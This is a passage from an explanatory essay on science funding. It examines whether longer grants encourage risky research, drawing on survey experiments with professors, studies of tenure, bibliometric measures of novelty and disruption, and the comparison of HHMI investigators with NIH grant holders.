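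Suppose that, in the example, the offer of one year followed by a review attracts fewer promising people, and less promising ones take their places. If three of the ten are promising instead of four, each promising researcher-year costs £200,000. If only two are, it costs about £271,000, more than under the five-year commitment. The short grant stops being cheaper per promising researcher-year once the funder loses a little under half of the promising researchers it would otherwise have attracted.

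Such large losses seem unlikely among established academics. In the survey by Myers and Tham, professors were willing to give up only about $50,000 of a grant, on average, to extend it by a year. But professors usually have a university post to fall back on. Someone whose grant pays their own salary, as many of the fund's grants did, might give up much more for a second guaranteed year.

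## Why grant length might matter little

The arguments for long and short grants both assume that researchers plan around the grant they hold, but many have other support. The professors in the survey by Myers and Tham earned an average of about $157,000 a year, about $25,000 of it from grants. On average, they had $431,000 in research money guaranteed over the next five years and expected to raise another $549,000. When one grant ends, someone in that position still has a job and probably some research money. An extra year on the grant adds little to how far ahead they can plan, so it may have little effect on the risks they take. On this view, job security, other income and the funder's choice of people all matter more than the length of any one grant.

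Most of the direct evidence for this view comes from two experiments in that survey, which ran from October 2022 to March 2023. Myers and Tham released the results as a working paper in December 2023, and there appears to be no journal version.

### A surprise grant of random length

In an experiment by Myers and Tham, 4,175 US professors each imagined unexpectedly receiving a grant to spend on any research they liked. The researchers randomly set each grant's amount between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. Each professor then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make to their research.

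The amount and the length varied independently, so the experiment separates the effect of time from that of money. Nobody chose their grant, so the results can't come from people seeking out grants that suit them. The table shows how many professors picked each change. It also shows the effect, in percentage points, of doubling the length or the amount while the other stays the same, converted from Myers and Tham's estimates.

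| Change to research | Share choosing it | Effect of doubling the length | Effect of doubling the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make ongoing projects larger | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Grant length had a clear effect only on speed. Professors with longer or larger grants put less weight on working faster, from which Myers and Tham infer that much of the racing in science is a race for resources. The professors spread that weight across the other four choices rather than moving it mainly to risk, and the estimated effect of length on risk was too small to distinguish from zero.

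Doubling a grant's length while keeping its total the same halves the money available each year. If the funder keeps the annual rate the same instead, doubling the length also doubles the total. Adding the two effects suggests that doubling both would raise the share choosing riskier projects by about two percentage points and lower the share choosing speed by nearly six.

More money led professors to expand their existing work, which is closer to exploitation than exploration. This surprised Myers and Tham, because drug companies that receive a windfall tend to explore more. One possible explanation is that new projects need specialists who are hard to find, such as a particular kind of postdoctoral researcher, so most of a large grant goes to existing work.

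The average effect of grant length on risk-taking hides a difference between tenured and untenured professors. In one of Myers and Tham's analyses, doubling grant length raised the share of tenured professors choosing riskier projects by about 2.9 percentage points and lowered the share of untenured professors doing so by about 3.6. The effect is modest even among tenured professors. By the same estimate, extending grants from five years to seven, as HHMI did, would raise the share of them choosing riskier projects by only about 1.4 points.

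Myers and Tham calculate that changing a grant's design by a realistic 15–30% would shift the share of professors choosing any one strategy by one or two percentage points. Shifting it by about ten points would require changing the grant by roughly $2 million, eight years or both. By comparison, they predict that for an average grant in the experiment, 59% of tenured professors would choose riskier projects, compared with 47% of untenured professors. Tenure was not assigned at random, so the 12-point gap may partly reflect age, reputation or temperament.

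### The price of another year

The other experiment measured how much funding professors would give up for more time. An imaginary donor offered each professor two grants. One lasted two to five years and had a stated amount. The other lasted six to ten years, and the professor named the amount that would make it equally attractive. Either way, the donor would pay at once, and any money left at the end would expire.

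The longer grant lasted 4.5 years more on average, and the typical professor would accept about $175,000 less for it. To turn such answers into a price, Myers and Tham assumed that a grant of amount A and duration D is worth

v = αA^γ D^(1−γ)

to a researcher. Here α is how much that researcher values grants in general, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight on money as opposed to time. If γ were 1, researchers would not care about length at all. The estimate was 0.77, which makes a 1% increase in the amount worth a little over three times as much as a 1% increase in length.

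The formula also gives the amount A′ that a researcher would accept for a grant of length D′ in place of the original one:

A′ = A(D/D′)^((1−γ)/γ).

For a grant of $782,000 over 3.5 years, the average in the experiment, professors would give up about $57,000 for an extra year. Leaving out the tenth of professors most willing to give up money lowers the figure to about $34,000, so $50,000 is a fair round number for a grant of that size. On the main estimate, the amount rises with the size of the grant, from about $25,000 for a fourth year on a three-year grant of $300,000 to about $167,000 on a three-year grant of $2 million.

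The average professor surveyed would accept a cut of about 8% to make a grant 30% longer. In 2015 NIH introduced a flexible award that, by Myers and Tham's figures, lasted about 30% longer than its usual grants but paid 10–20% less. The average professor would not have taken it for the extra time alone, though it also came with more freedom and less paperwork.

Myers and Tham conclude that professors do not see the length of a single grant as an important constraint, given the other funding they expect. This finding is about what professors want, and a longer grant could still improve their research. A professor might place little value on an extra year but use it for something risky that benefits other people more than it benefits the professor.

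### Who would choose a longer grant

Myers and Tham expect grant design to matter mainly by changing who applies, because professors differ in how much they value longer grants. They scored each professor on five traits and split the sample into fifths by score. An extra year was worth about $71,000 to the fifth expected to value longer grants most, and about $44,000 to the fifth expected to value them least.

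Suppose a funder replaces a grant of $782,000 over 3.5 years with one of $600,000 over eight years. By the formula, the average professor in the first group would accept as little as $571,000 for the eight-year grant, so they would welcome the change. The average professor in the second group would want at least $647,000, so they would rather keep the old grant.

The professors who would welcome longer but smaller grants tend to be younger, to need less money for their work and to be less successful at raising it. They also tend to describe their research and personal lives as less risky. A funder that offers such grants to encourage risk may therefore attract applicants who are more cautious. The effect is probably small, since the most risk-averse third of professors valued an extra year at $63,000 and the least risk-averse third at $52,000. The experiment also didn't observe actual grant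 applications. HHMI's awards avoid the problem because they are both long and large, so applicants don't have to give up money for time, and HHMI's reviewers do most of the selecting.

### How much weight the survey can bear

All of these answers are stated intentions, and the professors risked nothing by giving them. More than half chose riskier projects, perhaps because professors like to think of themselves as bold. Random assignment partly corrects for this, because boastful professors were as likely to receive a short grant as a long one. A more serious problem is that people were describing their plans on the day they received the grant. A guarantee of funding matters most after an early failure, and a professor filling in a survey may not foresee what they would do in the sixth year of a grant if their first idea had failed in the second.

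Only 3.3% of the professors invited completed the survey. Myers and Tham varied the rewards and reminders at random, and completion rose from 1.9% with no encouragement to about 4.5% with the most. They used this variation to test whether people who needed persuading gave different answers, and found little sign that they did. Respondents also had publication and grant records similar to those of everyone invited. But more than 95% of the professors given the most encouragement still did not complete the survey, and these checks are weak evidence of how they would have answered.

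Another limitation is that every professor had to pick exactly two changes, so the experiment measures priorities rather than amounts of risk. If a longer grant led someone to swap a fairly risky project for a very risky one, they might pick "riskier projects" under either grant, and the experiment would record no effect. It would also miss any increase in risk by someone who always ranked risk third, because they would never pick it. The small effects in the table therefore do not show that a longer grant would make little difference to how risky the work is.

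The result on tenure calls for particular caution because it came from searching dozens of characteristics for any that changed the effect of a grant. Such searches sometimes turn up chance patterns. Myers and Tham identified tenure with two statistical methods, but they applied both to the same survey answers. The result would be more convincing if another survey, or a trial with real grants, found the same difference.

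### Why security and length may work together

Such a difference would make sense, because a researcher needs both a job and money for the work to finish a long project, and a longer grant usually guarantees only the money.

On one-year grants, Paul has a 64% chance of staying funded long enough to finish his three-year experiment. If he has tenure, a three-year grant raises his chance of finishing to 100%, a gain of 36 percentage points. If he is untenured and has a 50% chance of keeping his job for three years, regardless of his funding, the same grant raises his chance of finishing from 32% to 50%, a gain of 18 points. Job security therefore doubles the benefit of the longer grant, and a longer grant likewise makes job security more useful.

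The timing of job decisions fits this explanation. According to Myers and Tham, professors awaiting a tenure decision had about two and a half years left on average, and contracts for those off the tenure track lasted about as long. An assistant professor who comes up for tenure in 2028 gains little protection from a grant that runs until 2033 instead of 2030. This would explain why longer grants did not encourage untenured professors to take risks, but not why they seemed to discourage them slightly. Myers and Tham also point out that tenured professors may have more reputation and resources to risk.

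### Research before and after tenure

If job security encourages risk-taking, researchers should take more risks once they get tenure. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025), Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues followed 12,611 US academics in 15 disciplines who gained tenure between 2012 and 2015. This observational study compares each person's papers from the five years before tenure with those from the five years after.

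On average, the number of papers rose steeply until about the year before tenure. It then stayed high in laboratory-based fields such as biology and chemistry, but fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. About two-thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic after tenure, and almost all of them also kept an old one. Their papers cited more unusual combinations of journals, a measure of novelty, but a smaller share ranked among the most cited 5% in their field and year.

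The increase in novelty was small. After adjusting for the author and the subfield, Tripodi and colleagues found that a paper published after tenure was 1.6 percentage points more likely to count as novel. When they adjusted for the journal instead of the subfield, the difference fell to 0.7 points. If a permanent job comes with so small a change, two more years on a grant seem unlikely to increase novelty much by themselves.

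Even that rise in novelty may not be due to tenure. The trend in the number of papers published changed direction sharply around the tenure decision, but the trend in novelty had no obvious break there. Novelty may have risen as people gained experience or moved away from the subjects of their doctorates. Tripodi and colleagues also tracked people from similar doctoral programmes who had not gained tenure, had moved to Europe or had joined US government laboratories. The number of papers they published changed smoothly, which suggests that the sharp turn is specific to tenure, but this comparison does not settle whether tenure made anyone's work more novel.

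Tripodi and colleagues consider the combination of more novel papers and fewer highly cited ones consistent with greater risk-taking. A simpler explanation for the fall in highly cited papers is that universities give tenure to people who have recently done well, partly through luck, so some decline would follow even if nobody changed how they worked. Riskier research should also produce both more outstanding results and more failures, but a lower share of highly cited papers is evidence only of the failures.

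Tenure does not provide research money. A tenured biologist still has to win grants to pay for staff and materials, and so has a reason to choose projects that reviewers will like. In Physics World's *Tenured scientists in the US slow down and produce less impactful work*, Tripodi suggests that teams and steady funding may help laboratory scientists stay productive after tenure. If job security and grant length work together, the effect should be largest among tenured researchers with long grants, a group the study did not examine separately.

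### When the grant is the whole income

Myers and Tham's results are hardest to apply to independent researchers who live on their grants. A longer grant and a secure job are separate things for a professor, but an independent researcher has no employer, so a guaranteed second year of funding provides both money for the work and job security. If Paul were in that position, the 50% chance of losing his job would not apply while the grant lasted.

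The price of $50,000 a year also does not apply to people who live on their grants. The longer grants in that experiment spread a fixed sum over more time, which suits a professor who wants to delay buying equipment. But someone living on $80,000 for one year would have only $40,000 a year if a funder stretched the same sum over two. They need a second year at the same pay, and the experiment did not measure the value of that.

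The respondents closest to this position were the 20% who were not on the tenure track and those who drew more of their pay from grants. Neither group showed a strong preference for time. Professors off the tenure track valued an extra year at about $61,000, compared with $56,000 for tenured professors, and longer grants did less to encourage risk-taking among them than among other professors. Those who drew more of their pay from grants put more weight on money relative to time. This is some evidence against the idea that insecure researchers would give up a great deal for a longer guarantee, though almost all of these respondents also had a university contract.

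Independent researchers also face something like a tenure decision when a grant runs out, because they need results to show an employer or the next funder. A two-year grant only delays that moment, so they may stay as cautious as the untenured professors. The survey cannot test this, because its shortest grant lasted two years. Extending a grant from six months to two years quadruples the time before someone needs to show results, and for many projects it determines whether they can have any by then.

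## How studies measure novelty and risk in published research

The survey by Myers and Tham recorded what professors said they would do with a grant. To find out what grant holders actually did, economists mostly study their papers. The common measures of novelty and risk use a paper's references, keywords or later citations.

### Unusual combinations of journals

Two popular measures of novelty are based on the journals a paper cites. They treat a new idea as a new combination of old ones, so a paper counts as novel if it draws on journals that authors rarely cite together.

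In 2017 Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan proposed a measure that looks for pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. A pair counts for more if the journals are distant, meaning that authors usually cite them alongside different journals. The score is

W = Σ(1 − s),

where the sum covers all the new pairs and s is the similarity of the two journals in each pair. The similarity is the cosine between their records of which journals authors cited them with over the previous three years. It is 0 if they had no companions in common.

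Suppose Ruth publishes a paper that cites two new pairs of journals. The first pair is an immunology journal and a soil science journal. Authors had previously cited the immunology journal alongside three other journals 3, 4 and 0 times, and the soil science journal alongside the same three 0, 4 and 3 times. The similarity is (3 × 0 + 4 × 4 + 0 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.64, so this pair adds 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 to the paper's score. The second pair is the immunology journal and a geology journal. Authors had never cited these two alongside any of the same journals, so their similarity is 0 and the pair adds 1, for a total score of 1.36.

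Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, describe a further rule under which a new pair of journals counts only if someone cites them together again within three years. This removes accidental pairings, but it also removes new combinations that nobody took up, which are often the ones that failed.

In 2013, Brian Uzzi and colleagues compared how often papers cite each pair of journals together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose the papers published in one year contain a million pairs of references, of which 10,000 include one journal and 5,000 include another. By chance, the two journals would appear together about 50 times. If they appear together only 5 times, and the chance count has a standard deviation of 7, the pair's score is (5 − 50)/7, or about −6.4. A paper's novelty depends on the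 10th percentile of its pairs' scores, and its conventionality depends on the median (Ke, Pan and Mao, *The geography of novel and atypical research*, 2025). A later version by Lee and colleagues uses the ratio of actual to expected pairs, which is 0.1 in this example.

Both measures miss new results in papers with ordinary reference lists, so a paper that overturns a theory will look conventional if it cites only its field's usual journals. References may also be a poor guide to where an idea came from. In 2018, Bornmann and a colleague interviewed researchers in their own field who had written landmark papers, and found that the ideas for those papers had come from practical problems and conversations with colleagues.

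### The disruption index

The disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017, measures whether later authors cite a paper instead of the work it built on. It is

D = (I − J)/(I + J + K),

where I is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, J is the number that cite both, and K is the number that cite only the references. Suppose ten later papers cite Ruth's paper or its references. Four cite only hers, one cites hers and a reference, and five cite only the references. Her score is (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3. If the four had cited her references too, it would be −0.5.

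The index is very sensitive to missing data. If a database is missing Ruth's reference list, all five papers that cite her count as disruptive and the other five drop out, so her score becomes 1, the maximum. In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025), review articles, which summarise earlier work, had an average score of −0.001, compared with 0.018 for the papers they cited. Removing papers with no recorded references, which made up less than 2.5% of the data, changed the averages to −0.006 for the reviews and −0.007 for the papers they cited, so the reviews scored slightly higher. Very short reference lists also inflate scores, according to *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025). Researchers have proposed many variants of the index, but they cannot tell which is best without knowing which citations reflect real intellectual influence.

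Even with perfect data, a high disruption index score may not mean a major advance. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* that the index captures how far a paper displaces its own most-cited reference. A paper that replaces a minor method could therefore score higher than a great discovery that authors cite together with the classic work it builds on. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. They argue that citing is a social practice, so citation patterns cannot show what is innovative unless we know why authors cite some papers and not others.

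Simultaneous discoveries cause another problem. If one of the two teams cites the other, every later paper that cites both lowers the citing team's score. *Have you published a disruptive paper?* (Physics World, 2026) reports on a machine-learning measure, applied to 55 million papers, that its inventors claim handles such cases better.

### Changes of topic

A project can be risky because it is new to the person attempting it. Azoulay and Greenblatt measure this kind of novelty, which they call pivoting, as the share of keyword pairs in a researcher's papers from a grant cycle that the researcher had not used in the previous five years. Professional indexers at the US National Library of Medicine assign the keywords, about 12 to each biomedical paper.

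A paper with 12 keywords has 66 pairs. If the researcher has already used nine of the keywords together, 36 pairs are old and 30 are new, so the score is 45%. The average in Azoulay and Greenblatt's data was about 73%, because even familiar keywords often appear in new pairs. A fairly high score is therefore normal and does not mean that a researcher has changed fields.

The study used the same keywords for two other measures. "Standing out" is the share of a grant's keyword pairs that do not appear in the abstracts of other grants assessed by the same panel for the same institute that year. "Novelty" is the share of pairs that first appeared anywhere in the medical literature within the previous three years. This share averaged about 8%.

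Pivoting is the closest of these measures to exploration, and some evidence suggests it is risky. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) cites work by Hill and colleagues showing that the impact of research falls steeply as researchers move away from their previous work. But measuring pivots misses the risk of persisting with one line of research. For example, James Allison would probably have scored low during his years working on CTLA-4.

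### Hits and flops

A study can look for risk-taking by ranking papers by citations against others from the same field and year, then counting the share of each researcher's papers in, say, the top 5% and the bottom quarter. An average researcher with 20 papers would have one in the top group and five in the bottom. A researcher with three in the top and nine in the bottom has probably taken more risks, while one with three in the top and only two in the bottom may be a better scientist.

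Azoulay and Greenblatt measure risk by the gap in citation percentile between a grant's most and least cited papers, but this gap tends to grow with the number of papers even if nobody takes more risk. If citation percentiles were random, the expected gap would be 67 points with five papers and 82 with ten. A longer grant produces more papers, so it could look riskier for this reason alone. When Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for the number and quality of papers, the difference in renewal rates between the safest and riskiest tenths of grants fell from 9.5 to 4.3 percentage points. They warn that this adjustment can introduce its own bias, because risk-taking affects how much a researcher publishes. They also tested the variance of the percentiles, which does not automatically grow with the number of papers.

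Citations also take time to accumulate. Franzoni reports that Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found in 2017 that novel papers were more likely than others to become highly cited, but also more likely to receive few or no citations. Novel papers took longer to become highly cited and appeared in less prestigious journals. A study that counts citations for only a few years may therefore classify a paper as unsuccessful before it becomes highly cited. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman's 2005 paper on modified messenger RNA, which later helped make Covid-19 vaccines possible, did not reach 500 citations until 2015.

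### Projects that leave no paper

Citation counts miss projects that never produce a paper, however long researchers wait before counting. Suppose Ruth starts ten risky projects. Six produce no paper, and the other four yield papers between the 80th and 95th percentiles for citations. Paul starts ten safe projects, each of which yields a paper between the 30th and 70th percentiles. Ruth has taken far more risk, but her published papers vary less in citation percentile than Paul's.

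Azoulay and Greenblatt left out grants that produced no papers, because most of their measures need at least one paper and the citation gap needs two. They acknowledge that truly failed projects are more likely to go unpublished than to appear in a minor journal. If long grants lead to more failures of this kind, a study of published papers will underestimate their effect on risk. Counting papers per researcher helps a little, though people also publish less because of illness, teaching or a slow experiment. More than 300 journals now accept studies before the results are known, according to Franzoni and Veugelers. This should leave a better record of negative results, but not of projects that researchers abandon before finishing the experiment.

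### Agreement with experts and between measures

Bornmann and colleagues tested both journal-based measures on papers published between 2013 and 2015, comparing the scores with the opinions of biologists who recommend and tag papers for F1000Prime. An increase of one standard deviation in Lee and colleagues' version of the Uzzi score was associated with 7.5% more "new finding" tags. The Wang score matched the biologists' opinions on only some tags, so Bornmann and colleagues questioned its use. This is a concern because the main study of ERC grants relies on the Wang score.

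Measures based on a paper's text may do better. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) introduced a text-based score that was higher, for each of the experts' novelty tags, among papers with that tag. The Uzzi score gave less consistent results. Franzoni and Veugelers report that text measures developed by Veugelers and two colleagues also identified Nobel Prize-winning papers better than citation-based measures. In both comparisons, researchers were testing their own measures, and identifying Nobel papers tests for success as well as novelty.

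The largest independent test is a competition that ended in 2026. Anajama (2026), in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project*, reports that 30 teams tried to predict the ratings that more than 41,000 experts gave 37,480 recent papers. An AI system that checks full texts and references made the most accurate predictions. The experts often disagreed, but they agreed enough for a computer to detect a consensus.

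Such systems still need checking in each new use. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that language models rated AI-written research questions as more novel than questions drawn from real papers, while experts preferred the questions from real papers. Expert ratings are also an imperfect standard. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) argues that reviewers' novelty scores at a machine-learning conference are a poor test of novelty metrics, because novelty and quality tend to go together, so a metric that detected only quality could pass.

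The measures also agree poorly with each other. The table gives the correlations that Azoulay and Greenblatt found across NIH grant cycles, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no linear relationship.

| | Citation gap | Disruption | Pivoting | Standing out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 0.40 | | | |
| Pivoting | −0.07 | 0.02 | | |
| Standing out | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.24 | |
| Novelty | −0.07 | −0.03 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
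| Number of papers | 0.51 | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.06 |

The highest correlation between any two of the four measures of risk is 0.40, partly because both rise with the number of papers, and it falls to about 0.27 after adjusting for that number. Azoulay and Greenblatt find the low correlations somewhat reassuring, because riskier work has lower renewal rates on all four measures despite their different flaws. But a study that uses only one measure may reach a conclusion that another measure would not support. *Novelpy* (2022), which introduced software for calculating such scores, found that results depended heavily on the measure and warned of cherry-picking.

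### Measuring risk before the result

Disagreement among reviewers can indicate a proposal's risk before anyone knows the outcome. At NIH, panel members score each proposal from 1 (best) to 9, and the agency ranks proposals mainly by the average. A proposal that every reviewer scores 3 has the same average as one that half score 1 and half score 5, but the variance is 0 for the first and 4 for the second.

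Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, tested whether scientists consider disagreement among reviewers when judging proposals. They asked biomedical researchers with NIH funding to rank real project abstracts with randomly assigned review scores. On average, the researchers would accept a mean score 0.1 points worse in return for one more unit of variance in the scores. They favored divisive proposals more strongly when the work was close to their own field. Carson and colleagues estimate that using these experts' preferences would reverse about 10% of funding decisions.

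Reviewers can agree that a project is risky, so disagreement is not the same as risk. They might all give a project a one-in-ten chance of producing a result worth 100 units. Its expected value is 10, the same as that of a project certain to produce 10, and if reviewers can give only one score, the two may look identical. Franzoni and Veugelers recommend scoring systems that let reviewers record the possibility of a breakthrough. If reviewers gave the probability and the value separately, the standard deviation would be 30 for the risky project and zero for the certain one.

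Outside researchers cannot easily apply these methods to past NIH grants, because the agency does not release individual reviewers' scores. Azoulay and Greenblatt therefore inferred the risk of a renewal proposal from the papers of the previous grant cycle, which assumes that a risky line of work stays risky. They found that renewal rates were 11.1 percentage points lower for the most disruptive tenth of cycles than for the least disruptive tenth. The same comparison showed a gap of 6.9 points for pivoting and 4.0 points for standing out.

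Researchers can test more directly, at least for novelty, when a funder shares its proposals. Franzoni and Veugelers describe a 2026 study in which Feliciani and colleagues examined ten years of applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder. Reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores, but after panel meetings the novel ones were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded. The average success rate was 21.4%. NIH renewals showed the opposite pattern for novelty, perhaps because researchers seeking renewal already have results to show.

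### What could detect an effect of grant length

Pivoting would probably give the earliest sign that longer grants change what researchers do. A study could compare each person's keywords from before the grant with those starting two or three years into it, when papers from the new work appear. It should follow people on long and short grants for the same number of years and include all their papers, because in Azoulay and Greenblatt's data only about 40% of the papers that researchers published during a grant cycle credited that grant. A rise in pivoting would show more exploration, but not necessarily more risk.

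The share of papers at both ends of the citation distribution is a better measure of risk, but it takes much longer to collect. If a five-year grant started in 2026, many of its papers would be out by 2032, and counting ten years of citations would take until 2042. The study would also need to be large. If longer grants raised the share of papers in the top 5% from 5% to 6%, a study would need about 8,200 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if every paper were independent. If longer grants doubled the share to 10%, about 430 papers in each group would be enough.

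A funder could measure risk-taking sooner by recording projects as well as papers. Reviewers would estimate each project's chance of success at the start, researchers would register any new project they switched to, and the funder would note which projects failed. With a five-year grant, most of the evidence would be available by the end of the fifth year, including failures that never become papers.

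## Howard Hughes investigators compared with holders of NIH project grants

In *Incentives and Creativity*, the most cited study in the debate over grant length, Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed as investigators between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who depended largely on NIH grants. They wanted to test Manso's theory that people explore more when a funder tolerates early failure and rewards late success. They followed the scientists' work up to 2006 and had to infer risk-taking mainly from published papers. The study is observational because the awards were not assigned at random.

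"Incentives and Creativity" opens with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who asked NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two that built on his earlier work. They thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH funded the grant but advised him to drop that project, and he put nearly all his effort into it instead. He had strong evidence within four years, NIH renewed the grant, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize. Capecchi later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if the results had come too late. The story illustrates the danger of a fixed deadline, but it also shows that an ordinary project grant could pay for a very risky experiment, because Capecchi ignored NIH's advice.

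### The two funding systems

The table compares the two systems as Azoulay and colleagues described them.

| | HHMI investigator | NIH R01 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually 5 years at first | 3 to 5 years |
| What the money is for | The researcher's work in general | A described project |
| Renewal | Five papers, a short proposal and an oral defence; about six weeks | A detailed application; at least three months |
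| After a failed renewal | Two more years of reduced funding | Funding stops |
| Feedback | Detailed advice from leading scientists | Written comments of uneven quality |

The difference in grant length was modest. Azoulay and colleagues call three years typical for an R01, but their records of grant lengths go back to the 1970s. According to a critique on the research blog Nintil from about the end of 2020, fewer than a tenth of R01s run for three years or less.

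The difference in how long researchers could expect to stay funded was much larger. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remainder at the second. If the second rate held for every later review and each term lasted five years, a new investigator could expect about four terms (1 + 0.845/0.283), or 20 years. The same rough method gave about nine years for a new R01 holder.

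HHMI's first review was also lenient. Among 71 investigators, neither the number of papers they had published nor the number of highly cited papers detectably affected whether HHMI renewed them the first time. At the second review, each extra paper among the most cited 1% in its year raised the chance of renewal by about five percentage points. These figures rest on fewer than 20 failed renewals at each review, but they match what investigators believed about the process. Many could plan on close to ten years before poor results counted heavily against them.

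### Finding comparable scientists

HHMI investigators were already very successful when HHMI appointed them, so comparing them with average NIH grantees would have been misleading. The ideal comparison would have been with people who narrowly missed appointment, but Azoulay and colleagues had no data on them. They used winners of five prizes for young life scientists, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships, as the comparison group instead. The prizes were one-off awards worth about a third of a typical R01, so winners still had to raise money from NIH.

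Even these prizewinners had weaker records than the future investigators, with an average of 3.7 papers in the top 1% before the appointments, compared with 8.5. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each person's probability p of becoming an investigator, using their highly cited papers as head of a laboratory, NIH funding, gender, career age, degree and field. They gave each prizewinner a weight proportional to p/(1 − p), so those who most resembled investigators counted most. They left out four investigators whose records no prizewinner could match, and 45 prizewinners with very little chance of appointment.

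They then compared how much each person's output changed between 1986–1994 and 1998–2006. Suppose one prizewinner had a 50% chance of appointment and another had a 20% chance, which gives them weights of 1 and 0.25. If the first published four more top papers in the later period and the second published nine more, their weighted average increase is (1 × 4 + 0.25 × 9)/1.25 = 5. If an investigator published eight more, the estimated effect of the appointment is 8 − 5 = 3 papers.

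Comparing changes removes the effect of constant traits, such as lasting differences in ability. Weighting is meant to adjust for careers that were already on different paths. Even together, these methods fail if HHMI chose people for promise that does not appear in the data.

### More papers, and many more highly cited ones

The table shows how much more investigators published than prizewinners did, using figures converted from the study's estimates. The last column gives the results from the method that Azoulay and colleagues prefer.

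| Papers, by citations | Simple comparison | Change over time | Change over time, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | +52% | +19% | +39% |
| Top 25% | +67% | +24% | +31% |
| Top 5% | +108% | +34% | +55% |
| Top 1% | +162% | +44% | +97% |
| Bottom 25% | +20% | +21% | +17% |

All the methods show the largest increase among the most cited papers, but the size of that increase is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around the preferred estimate for the top 1% runs from about 23% to 215%. None of the estimates for the bottom quarter is distinguishable from zero.

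For the first three years after appointment, the two groups published at similar rates. Investigators began to publish more only after four or five years, as one would expect if they spent the early years on projects that were slow to produce results. Azoulay and colleagues asked eight current and former investigators about this period. Some had started on a new disease or organism straight away, but others had waited until their first renewal before branching out. Even a five-year term with a lenient review apparently did not make them feel secure enough to do so sooner.

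Investigators also changed topic more. On average, 8.5% of the keywords on their later papers had appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4% for prizewinners. After adjusting for other differences, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that the overlap was about 10% lower for investigators. A wider range of journals also cited investigators' work. Their keywords were slightly newer to science, by about 2.7% on the preferred estimate. Keywords were about 23 years old on average, so the difference is roughly seven months. Nintil misreads the estimate as 0.027 years and dismisses it. Seven months is still small, though, and the unweighted comparison over time showed no clear difference.

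### Do more flops mean more risk?

A second test compared each scientist's later papers with their earlier ones. A later paper was a hit if it ranked above everything the scientist had published before the appointment date, and a flop if it ranked below everything. Azoulay and colleagues emphasized this test because talent and money alone should not produce more flops.

Investigators had more hits than similar prizewinners and, by the study's summary figure, 35% more flops. Azoulay and colleagues argue that this is hard to explain if HHMI simply picked stars and took credit for their success.

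But investigators also published more papers overall, which gave them more chances to produce a flop. In the two weighted comparisons that include flops, investigators had 31% and 37% more flops than prizewinners, and 26% and 25% more papers, respectively. The share of their papers that flopped was only about 4% to 9% higher. This calculation is rough because the study estimated flops and total output in slightly different ways, but it suggests that most of the extra flops came from extra papers. A larger laboratory could produce more papers and more flops without taking more risk.

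A flop in this sense may be an ordinary paper. In the study's example, the least cited paper that Iva Greenwald, an investigator at Columbia University, published before her appointment was at the 52nd percentile, so three later papers at the 32nd, 44th and 50th percentiles all counted as flops. The data also omit projects that never led to a paper. The evidence that investigators had more outstanding successes is much stronger than the evidence that they had more failures, so the case for greater risk-taking depends heavily on the changes in topic.

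### What the award combined

Even if HHMI caused the whole difference, the study could not show how much of it came from grant length, because HHMI investigators also received several other things.

The most obvious difference between the two groups is money. The average R01 provided $225,000 a year in direct costs in 2007, while Nintil puts HHMI's support at around $1 million a year. Investigators could also keep applying to NIH. They made fewer applications than prizewinners between 2003 and 2008 (3.2 on average, compared with 5.1), and reviewers scored them less favourably, but they still raised an average of $4.3 million from NIH over their careers. Azoulay and colleagues concede that investigators did not publish more papers per dollar. They add that papers per dollar may be a poor measure of productivity if good ideas are scarce, and that their results on changes of topic are less open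 to the objection about funding.

The freedom to switch projects may matter as much as the length of a grant. Azoulay and colleagues extended Manso's model to compare a researcher who must stick to one project with one who may switch, and showed that the freedom to switch can make exploring worthwhile where it otherwise wouldn't be. In the earlier example of Ruth and Paul, the known method succeeds with probability 0.5 each year and the new one with probability 0.41 at first. If a five-year grant ties Ruth to the new method, she can expect 5 × 0.41 = 2.05 successes, fewer than the 2.50 she would get from the known one. Adding years to the grant would not close that gap. If she may go back to the known method after a failure, she can expect 2.73. In this example, a longer grant encourages exploration only if it also lets her switch methods.

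HHMI investigators had other advantages. According to Nintil, HHMI requires them to spend 75% of their time on research, a protection that R01 holders do not get. They also met annually with other investigators and could attract unusually good trainees. The 73 investigators trained 83 future winners of the same early-career prizes, while the 393 prizewinners trained 90. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that adventurous students may have sought out HHMI laboratories, in which case some of the extra exploration came from the students.

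Prestige seems to explain less. If people cite investigators more because of their title, papers the investigators wrote before their appointment should also gain citations after it. Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang tested this in a separate 2010 paper and found only a very modest effect.

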